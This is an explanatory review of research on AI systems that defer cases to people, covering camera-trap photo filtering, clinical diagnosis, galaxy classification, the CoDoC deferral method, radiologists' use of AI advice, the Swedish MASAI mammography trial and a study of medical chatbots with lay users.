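The ideal rule is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right on this case as the classifier's best answer:

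defer if P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ the largest P(*y* = *k* | *x*) over all possible answers *k*

A classifier that gives its best answer a 60% chance of being right should therefore defer to someone who gets such cases right 75% of the time, but not to someone who gets them right 50% of the time. The person may have information that the classifier lacks, as a doctor does after examining a patient, but the rule only requires knowing how often the person is right when the classifier's input is similar.

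A computer can't easily minimise a raw count of errors, so Mozannar and Sontag train a neural network on a smoother substitute. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers, and the network spreads its probability *p* over the whole list. The loss on each training case is

−log *p*(*y*) − [*m* = *y*] log *p*(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 otherwise. The network always gains from putting probability on the right answer, and it also gains from putting some on "defer" whenever the person was right. In the 60% and 75% example, the best possible network gives its top answer 0.60/1.75 = 0.34 and "defer" 0.75/1.75 = 0.43, so it defers, as the ideal rule requires. Training both functions together also lets a simple classifier neglect the cases that people handle well and concentrate on the others.

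This theory assumes that a person is just as likely to get a case right when the AI has deferred it as when there is no AI. Madras and colleagues call the human decision-maker a "fixed, unknown black-box", and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the expert as "a fixed predictor".

### What a fall in human accuracy costs

An invented example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a system has to sort 1,000 images. The AI decides 700 and gets 90% of them right. It defers the other 300 to people. The AI would have scored 60% on those 300, while people scored 75% on them in earlier tests without any AI.

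| | Right among the AI's 700 | Right among the other 300 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 630 | 180 | 81.0% |
| Deferral, people at 75% | 630 | 225 | 85.5% |
| Deferral, people at 65% | 630 | 195 | 82.5% |
| Deferral, people at 60% | 630 | 180 | 81.0% |

On paper, deferral adds 4.5 points. If something about the way people receive the cases lowers their accuracy to 65%, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points, and at 60% it is gone. The organisation would then be paying people to review 300 images for nothing. In general,

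gain over the AI alone = share of cases deferred × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

The AI's designers choose what share of cases the AI decides itself, and they can measure its accuracy on those cases directly. People's accuracy on the deferred cases is uncertain because the deferral itself may affect it.

### Filtering photographs from the Serengeti

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from camera traps in the Serengeti. Conservationists use these photographs to study animal populations. The cameras take a picture when something moves nearby, but about seven in ten pictures show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. The task was to separate the empty pictures from those with an animal, which can be hard when the animal is camouflaged, far away or partly out of the frame.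 Volunteers had already labelled the pictures, and the researchers treated their consensus as the right answer.

A group of AI models gave each picture a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to contain an animal. The system deferred to a person on any picture whose score fell between two thresholds and decided the rest itself. Bondi and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and looked for the one that gave the highest combined accuracy, using the volunteers' recorded answers as the human decisions. Individual volunteers agreed with the consensus on 96.1% of pictures and the AI alone on 97.2%. Choosing perfectly between the two for every picture would have reached 99.4%.

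The researchers chose to defer about 1% of pictures, which came to 1,297 in a test set of about 150,000. The AI was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred, so the thresholds did pick out pictures it was more likely to get wrong. Bondi and colleagues estimated that people would have to check about 1,000 pictures a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most three hours instead of 302. The 302 hours look roughly nine times too high, because the researchers also assume that an easy picture takes one second, but the saving would still be large.

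They then recruited 198 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. After a short introduction to camera traps and ten practice pictures with AI assistance, each person judged 80 deferred pictures on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". The researchers chose the 80 so that the AI was right on half of them. Each person saw 20 pictures with each of four messages, and the researchers varied which pictures came with which message.

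| What the message revealed | Example | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral only | "AI model deferred." | 61.9% |
| Deferral and prediction | "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present." | about 58.9% |
| Neither | No message | 58.4% |
| Prediction only | "AI model predicts no animal present." | about 56.4% |

(The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues give for pairs of messages.)

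People were most accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Their accuracy was 3.5 points higher than with no message (*p* < 0.001). Across all four messages, mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 3 points and showing the prediction lowered it by 2.4. Both effects were significant.

### Why the prediction did harm

The AI's prediction was right half the time, but showing it alone hurt accuracy more than it helped. Compared with no message, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the AI had right and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures the AI had wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

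Bondi and colleagues explain the imbalance by how often people already agreed with the AI. With no message, people gave the same answer as the AI on 69.6% of the pictures it had right and 44.9% of those it had wrong, so a correct prediction could change fewer people's answers than a wrong one. People were also more likely to follow the prediction when they were unsure of their own answer. This is a reason to be careful with any AI that is least reliable on the cases people find hard, because those are the cases where they will rely on it most.

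The experiment probably overstates how much harm the prediction would do in practice. In the full set of deferred pictures, the AI was right 57.7% of the time, not 50% as in the experiment. If the gains and losses stayed the same, the prediction alone would lower accuracy there by about 0.7 points instead of nearly 2.

It's less clear why mentioning the deferral helped. Bondi and colleagues think people took it as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't record how long people spent on each picture. People may also have taken less care when the message was missing. The AI had deferred on all 80 pictures, but the participants didn't know that, and someone who had seen "AI model deferred" on some pictures might reasonably have assumed the others were easier. In that case, part of the 3.5-point difference comes from people trying less hard on pictures without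 the message.

Two experts who worked with the Serengeti pictures took the same survey. Both did better when they knew about the deferral, although the messages combined somewhat differently for each. The researchers don't expect their ranking of messages to hold for other data, other tasks or more skilled people.

### Why recorded answers can mislead

Most evaluations of deferral use previously recorded answers. Researchers collect people's answers to every case with no AI present, collect the AI's answers separately, and then apply the deferral rule to both sets. They count the AI's answer when the rule assigns a case to the AI, and the person's recorded answer when it defers. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on simulated experts and on recorded human labels, and Madras and colleagues used simulated decision-makers. Bondi and colleagues also used recorded answers to set their thresholds.

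The method lets researchers test thousands of rules on one set of recorded answers without recruiting anyone again. But those answers come from people who didn't know that an AI would be sorting the cases, saw no message about it, and saw easy and hard cases mixed together. A replay gives only one figure for human accuracy on the deferred pictures, while the Serengeti experiment produced four that differed by more than five points, even though the people and the pictures were the same.

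The message shown to participants can determine whether deferral is worthwhile. The AI would have been right on 57.7% of the full set of deferred pictures. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message, so handing the pictures to them would have gained almost nothing. With the deferral-only message, they were right 61.9% of the time. This comparison is rough because the 80 pictures in the experiment included a larger share of the AI's mistakes than the full set did. These figures also can't be fairly compared with the volunteers' 96.1%, which covers easy pictures as well as hard ones and comes from different people.

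The improvement made little difference to this filter. A gain of 3.5 percentage points on 1,297 pictures is about 45 more correct answers out of 150,000, which raises the system's accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. The same improvement would matter much more in a system that deferred 30% of its cases, or one where each deferred case was a patient, as when hospitals divide scans between AI and radiologists.

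Replay is still a sensible way to discard bad rules with little effort. Its estimates can be too low as well as too high, since the best message in the Serengeti experiment raised accuracy. But if people beat the AI by only a few points on the deferred cases in a replay, that doesn't establish that deferral will work, because the wording of a message could erase an advantage of that size.

### Clinicians whose AI withholds a diagnosis

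In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination, and each has its own standard treatment. Each clinician decided on treatment for three patients without AI and then for six more with it.

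The AI gave a separate score for each disease. It showed every score to 125 of the clinicians. For the other 134, it withheld the scores that were likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so the system hid every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. No real system could choose this well, so the design tests how clinicians respond to deferral when the choice of what to withhold is nearly perfect.

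On the predictions that the system would withhold, the clinicians' treatment decisions came out as follows:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Omitted a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

A replay would have counted clinicians as returning to 62% accuracy when the AI deferred. They reached 55%. That drop was not statistically significant, but the rise in omitted treatments was. Deferral stopped the AI's errors from causing unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still omitted needed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that too little treatment may be more dangerous for these patients than too much.

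They suggest that when the AI deferred on a disease, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it. All clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm beforehand that deferral didn't mean this, but they may not have remembered it later. The diseases with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. The Serengeti task had only one question per picture, so when the AI deferred, nothing else on the screen drew attention away from that question. This may be why deferral did harm in the clinical study and helped in the Serengeti one.

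Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI). This fits the idea that people take deferral as a sign of difficulty, but here their decisions were no better.

The three cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the later omissions. Omissions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience with the tools might account for this difference, but the researchers didn't test it for significance, and the experienced group was also older and contained more physicians.

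### Galaxies that are nearly all of one kind

Deferral also changes which cases people see. A model is often least confident about the kind of case that was rare in its training data, so it may defer mostly those cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Too Much of the Same* with a model that classified photographs of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. When they made one of the two kinds rare in the training data, its share of the deferred photographs rose from 51% to 90% under one deferral method and by a similar amount under another.

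They then gave 226 people 150 galaxy pictures each. Half of the galaxies were smooth for one group, 90% for another, and 10% for the third. All three groups had the same instructions and got no feedback on their answers.

People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when these made up 90% of the pictures, 72% when they made up half, and 79% when they made up 10%. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% to 66% in the unbalanced ones. The drop is as large as the one in the invented example, which removed two-thirds of the benefit of deferral.

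Pesenti and colleagues report that the mix had no significant overall effect on accuracy, which seems to contradict these averages. Their statistical test probably found no effect because it gives both kinds of galaxy equal weight, so better results on the rare kind cancel out worse results on the common one. A system's error rate instead gives every picture equal weight, and most of the pictures are of the common kind.

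People made more mistakes here on what was common, which is surprising because studies of airport security and cancer screening have found that people tend to miss things that are rare. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix. A student who has answered "A" five times in a row may start to doubt the sixth "A" for the same reason.

Their evidence for this explanation is that in the lopsided groups, people who switched answers after a long run of identical ones were more often wrong. This pattern would tend to appear even if people judged each picture separately. When 90% of the galaxies are smooth, a long run of identical answers is usually a run of "smooth", and switching to "not smooth" is usually a mistake because the next galaxy is probably smooth too. There is good evidence that people became less accurate on the common kind, but not that this explanation is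 the reason.

The researchers suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, which would be easy to try. Another approach is to build changes in human accuracy into the deferral rule. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating experts as "static oracles" and models how their accuracy falls with workload. Modelling fatigue wouldn't have helped with the galaxies, where accuracy stayed level throughout the 150 pictures.

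### Silence and the advice that follows it

An AI's silence on one case can also affect how people treat its advice on the next. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They gave an answer, saw any advice from the AI and could then change their answer. For one group, the AI advised on every decision. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four, and the researchers told participants that it advised only when its input was likely to help. In fact, the researchers had picked those two decisions at random, and all the advice in both groups was sound.

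Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 38.2% of answers changed to the AI's recommendation if it had always advised, and 53.3% if it had sometimes given no advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of sometimes withholding advice differed significantly between the two kinds of people (*p* = 0.016).

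Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort. Confident people found the task less demanding when the AI was sometimes silent, and people who found it less demanding accepted more advice. But the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 points. When the AI was silent for one group, it recommended an equally good alternative to the other group, even to people who had already chosen well. Confident people might have tired of that kind of advice rather than of advice in general, although the researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later.

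Accepting the AI's advice made no difference to accuracy when someone's first answer was already good. In an exploratory analysis, though, the AI's silence on some cases improved confident people's final answers, relative to everyone else's, on the cases where it did give advice. An evaluation limited to the cases where the AI stayed silent would miss this effect.

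## Medical images: dividing cases between AI and radiologists

A hospital can let an AI decide some scans alone, have it advise the radiologist on every scan, or use it to help choose how many radiologists read each one. Researchers have studied these options in a simulation on old scans, an experiment with practising radiologists, and a randomised trial of breast screening. The results of the simulation and the experiment both support letting the AI decide some cases alone. The trial didn't test this, because a radiologist still read every scan, but it provides the best evidence that AI can help a screening programme find more cancers with less work.

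### Learning from past readings when to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a deferral system called CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Most of the researchers worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023. CoDoC uses the score that an existing AI has given a scan, not the scan itself, to decide whether to accept the AI's prediction or send the scan to clinicians. A hospital can therefore add CoDoC to a commercial product that it isn't allowed to modify. Methods that train the classifier and the deferral rule together wouldn't work with such a product.

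CoDoC learns from past cases, each of which must include the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the correct diagnosis. For breast cancer, the diagnosis comes from a biopsy or later follow-up. CoDoC then estimates, for each possible score, whether the clinicians' decisions or the AI's would give better results.

"Better" is defined by sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the reader clears. Suppose an AI flags mammograms (breast X-rays) scoring above 0.5, and 5% of women with cancer and 4% of healthy women score between 0.4 and 0.5. The AI would clear all of these women. If clinicians had flagged 60% of those with cancer and 10% of the healthy women, deferring every case in this range to the clinicians would raise sensitivity by 3 percentage points and lower specificity by 0.4 points. CoDoC's designers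 choose how much weight to give each measure, and CoDoC defers wherever doing so improves the weighted result.

Cancer is rare in screening, so a narrow band of scores may contain only two or three cancers. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores so that chance patterns in so few cases don't skew them. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing worked better than searching directly for the best cut-off scores when they had few past cases, but no better when they had many.

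### CoDoC's results on recorded scans

The researchers tested CoDoC on breast screening in the UK and the US. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity:

| Setting | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferring to two readers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| UK, deferring to one reader | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 64.4%, 96.5% |
| US, same AI at a new site | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% | 50.0%, 91.2% |
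| US, AI from another developer | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |

The UK test set contained 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists normally read each UK mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Deferring to this process only when necessary cut readings by two-thirds, from 2.1 per woman to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report in their abstract that false positives fell by 25%, although the specificities in their table imply a fall of about 21% (from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%). Recalls for further tests fell from 48 per 1,000 women to 41.

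They also claim that CoDoC with a single reader beat the UK's double reading while needing only 0.15 readings per woman. Its specificity was higher, but its sensitivity was 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for double reading, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The researchers counted sensitivity as "non-inferior" (not unacceptably worse) if it fell by less than five percentage points, and a screening programme might well set a stricter limit.

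The impressive result in the last row also depends on very few cases. The test set had about 30 exams with a malignant tumour, of which the radiologists missed one and the AI alone missed four.

For tuberculosis, the researchers tested CoDoC with five commercial AI products on chest X-rays from 23,954 people at screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The task was to decide who should have a laboratory test. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points with three of the products, without a significant loss of sensitivity. With the two most accurate products, it did not significantly improve on the AI alone.

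To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two, Dvijotham and colleagues trained the system on the test cases and allowed it to defer on up to ten separate score ranges. Even with this advantage, it hardly improved on the AI alone. Radiologists may still have caught some of the AI's errors, but the system couldn't identify those cases from the scores. A hospital could run this check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

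All these results come from replaying past decisions. No clinician read a scan after CoDoC had deferred it, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the research as set in a "hypothetical medical setting". The researchers checked that CoDoC also helped with readers whose decisions it hadn't learned from. They didn't check whether readers would be as accurate on deferred scans as on their usual mix, and the Serengeti and galaxy experiments give reason to doubt that they would be. A reader who used to see every mammogram would see perhaps one in seven, and a much higher share of those would be doubtful.

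### Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions

Most AI tools approved for radiology in the US advise a radiologist instead of deciding alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) tested this arrangement on 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's hospitals, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and did not receive the history.

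For each possible finding, radiologists gave the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many read different patients in each of the four conditions. Others read the same patients with and without the AI, which let the researchers see how the advice changed a radiologist's opinion of the same scan. One group did this in four sessions at least two weeks apart, so they were less likely to remember the earlier predictions.

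Most chest conditions have no definitive test that every patient receives, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. "Accuracy" here means agreement with these experts, so a radiologist who spotted something all five would miss would count as wrong. The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

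The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4.0%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they had the AI's predictions.

The average combines gains and losses that cancelled each other out. Advice helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. It also helped when the radiologist had been unsure and did harm when the radiologist had been confident that a finding was absent.

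### Counting the same X-ray twice

A perfectly rational reader could not become less accurate on average by receiving more information, because they could give it no more weight than it deserved. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted their estimates to this equation:

log-odds with the AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds without the AI

Odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so 75% corresponds to odds of 3. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Someone who weighs everything correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. The researchers call this automation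 neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate study of how people use AI recommendations, also reports automation neglect.

The AI's advice did harm because radiologists treated its prediction as independent evidence, a mistake the researchers call signal dependence neglect. The AI and the radiologist had looked at the same X-ray, so their opinions rested partly on the same information. Automation neglect can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who adjusts an estimate only slightly in the right direction still ends up more accurate than one who doesn't adjust it at all.

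A hypothetical case shows how this can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, and for one patient the radiologist puts the probability at 60% and the AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's score seems to support the finding because it is well above 10%, and with the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 67%. But if the AI usually gives higher scores to scans that look this suspicious and do have the finding, a score of 30% is evidence against it, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate.

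Agarwal and colleagues divided the readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to the AI's evidence. The error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict, which averaged 22 percentage points overall:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Understates the AI's evidence | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
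| Overstates the AI's evidence | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Reverses the AI's evidence | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their share of readings, the changes average about +0.2 points, which is almost zero. The large benefit in a quarter of readings offset smaller losses in the rest.

The model describes the radiologists' answers well, but it doesn't show what they were thinking. Some may have distrusted the AI, and others may have misunderstood its scores. Agarwal and colleagues also had to estimate each radiologist's private information from the probabilities the radiologist gave without the AI, which leave out anything the radiologist noticed but didn't express in a number.

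### Giving each case to one reader

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction should decide it. They assumed that a radiologist's reading cost $10 and the AI's cost nothing, and repeated the calculation for different costs of missing a diagnosis.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If it cost far more, radiologists would be involved in about half of the cases, and would work without the AI in most of those. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist who had seen its assessment. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without it. As a result, having a radiologist read the image with the AI's help was rarely the best choice.

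The conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to misuse the advice. Someone who combined the two opinions correctly would be more accurate than the AI or most radiologists, and the same calculation would assign many more cases to joint reading. The participants learned only from written and video instructions and 50 example cases, and never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

Radiologists may respond to AI differently as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or just become more willing to defer to it. Death rates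 didn't change, but they are a crude measure of whether each diagnosis was right.

The recommendation to divide cases has the same weakness as CoDoC, because it relies on how accurate radiologists were on a full mix of patients. The paper acknowledges that a real system could change how difficult radiologists expect their cases to be. The experiment provides good evidence that this kind of advice didn't help these radiologists, but only a calculation supports the proposed alternative.

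### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a division of labour between AI and radiologists in routine breast screening in Sweden. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, of 52,872 women, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI. The other 53,043 had AI-supported screening.

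In the AI group, a commercial product called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, but it never cleared a woman without a radiologist reading her mammogram.

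An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women was mainly a safety check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports its results as 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.052). Recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that later analyses of the whole trial found a 29% increase in cancers detected at screening and a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. This arrangement could reduce the workload by at most about half, because every scan still had at least one reader.

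| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last two rows come from the final paper, which the medical reference service epocrates summarises. The difference in sensitivity was significant (*p* = 0.031).

### Cancers that appear between screenings

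Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily good for women, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), therefore looked at interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

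Better reading of screening mammograms could prevent some interval cancers, but far from all. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 31.1% of cases. In the other 68.9%, they saw nothing abnormal, perhaps because the tumour had grown quickly since the scan.

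In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning that any increase in interval cancers was smaller than a preset limit, and it met that standard. The detection rates and sensitivities imply about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.8 without, or roughly 82 and 94 women. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

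AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, so the AI found them earlier. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating them would have done harm for no benefit.

According to the position paper, the extra cancers were mostly small, invasive tumours that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or aggressive. This is encouraging, but later screening rounds would be better evidence. If AI only finds the same cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next round.

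### What the trial settles

MASAI provides much stronger evidence than a replay of old scans because it was randomised and its results reflect how radiologists actually behaved. If they became careless on low-risk scans or paid too much attention to the AI's marks, the resulting missed cancers could show up as interval cancers. A simulation or an experiment on past patients cannot measure how such behaviour affects interval cancers.

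But the trial compared two complete arrangements, so it can't show which part of the AI-supported one was responsible. The risk score might have made radiologists more alert to high-risk scans, or the marks might have drawn their attention to small tumours, or both. The trial also can't show whether a radiologist does better with AI than without it, because each scan in the comparison group had two readers.

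The result is therefore compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that AI advice had no average benefit. They gave radiologists a list of probabilities for chest findings, while Transpara marked places on a mammogram. A radiologist who has overlooked a small tumour can look again at a marked spot and judge it directly, but a probability doesn't show where to look. This might explain the different results, although no one has tested it by giving the same radiologists both kinds of advice.

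MASAI doesn't confirm CoDoC's main promise either. Most of the work CoDoC saves radiologists comes from letting the AI clear women without one, and no woman in MASAI was cleared this way. A trial of CoDoC would have to follow the women cleared by the AI alone and count their interval cancers.

### Other hospitals, populations and products

The benefits depend heavily on how a country already screens. In the US, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so MASAI's rule of assigning one or two readers would save no work there and would add readings for high-risk scans. To reduce the workload, a US hospital would have to let the AI decide some scans alone, which no trial described here has tested.

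Readers in different countries also make different trade-offs. Under ordinary reading, about 2% of women were called back in MASAI and 4.8% in CoDoC's UK data, but 12.7% and 15.9% in its two US datasets. A system that avoids false positives could therefore prevent many more recalls in the US. Screening intervals differ too. Most Swedish women receive an invitation every 18 months to two years, and British women every three years. The longer gap leaves more time for interval cancers to appear.

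CoDoC's results give some evidence that a deferral rule can be moved to another hospital if it learns from local cases. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested their first mammography AI at a US centre that had supplied none of its training data, the AI was less accurate. After they retrained the deferral rule on cases from that centre, the combination had higher specificity than the radiologists at the same sensitivity, with about half the readings. This result is useful evidence about adapting to different patients and scanners, but it too comes from recorded decisions.

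Radiologists differ as much as hospitals do in how they use AI and whether it helps them. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them. An average from one hospital may therefore be a poor guide to results at another where staff use the same product differently.

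One way to reduce this dependence is to hide the AI's opinion until the radiologists have given theirs. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the mammogram went to a discussion between radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. This keeps the AI from influencing the first readings, but it saves the hospital no reading time.

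When MASAI ended, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. That headline gets the interval-cancer result wrong. The European position paper cites non-randomised studies in which cancer detection rose by 17% and 18%. These studies make it less likely that the increase in MASAI was due to chance, but differences between the women or the radiologists could account for part of the 17% and 18% gains.

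Different versions of the same product can also score scans differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that on past mammograms, Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were nearly identical, at 45.0% and 44.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists but would still leave more than half of the interval cancers with one. An update therefore changes which scans two radiologists read, so a hospital that installs one would need to check its own recall and interval-cancer rates again.

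## Medical chatbots and exam questions: benchmark scores against results with users

In a British experiment from February 2026, chatbots working alone named a relevant medical condition about 95% of the time, but people who consulted the same chatbots named one less than 35% of the time. People who used a search engine or their own knowledge did better than the chatbot users. Like the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot users made poor use of the AI's advice, and they often left out relevant symptoms. In a second experiment, with exam questions in mathematics, physics and ethics, a model's score when working alone also poorly predicted how well people did with it.

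### Ten invented patients

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed which of five levels of care was right for each: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

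In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. The answer key for this case includes meningitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Each scenario contained irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what was important.

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers), without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

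Each participant completed one or two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant. To test the models alone, the researchers gave each model the full scenario text and the same two questions, 60 times per scenario.

### The models alone and with users

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
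| Named a relevant condition: model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition: people using it | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care: model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Chose the right level of care: people using it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

(The figures for people are upper limits that Bean and colleagues give for all three groups.)

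The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), so its success rate was at most about 48%. It was also better at naming the most dangerous possibilities. Bean and colleagues write in their abstract that chatbot users were "no better than the control group" on either measure, but this understates the result for conditions, where chatbot users did significantly worse.

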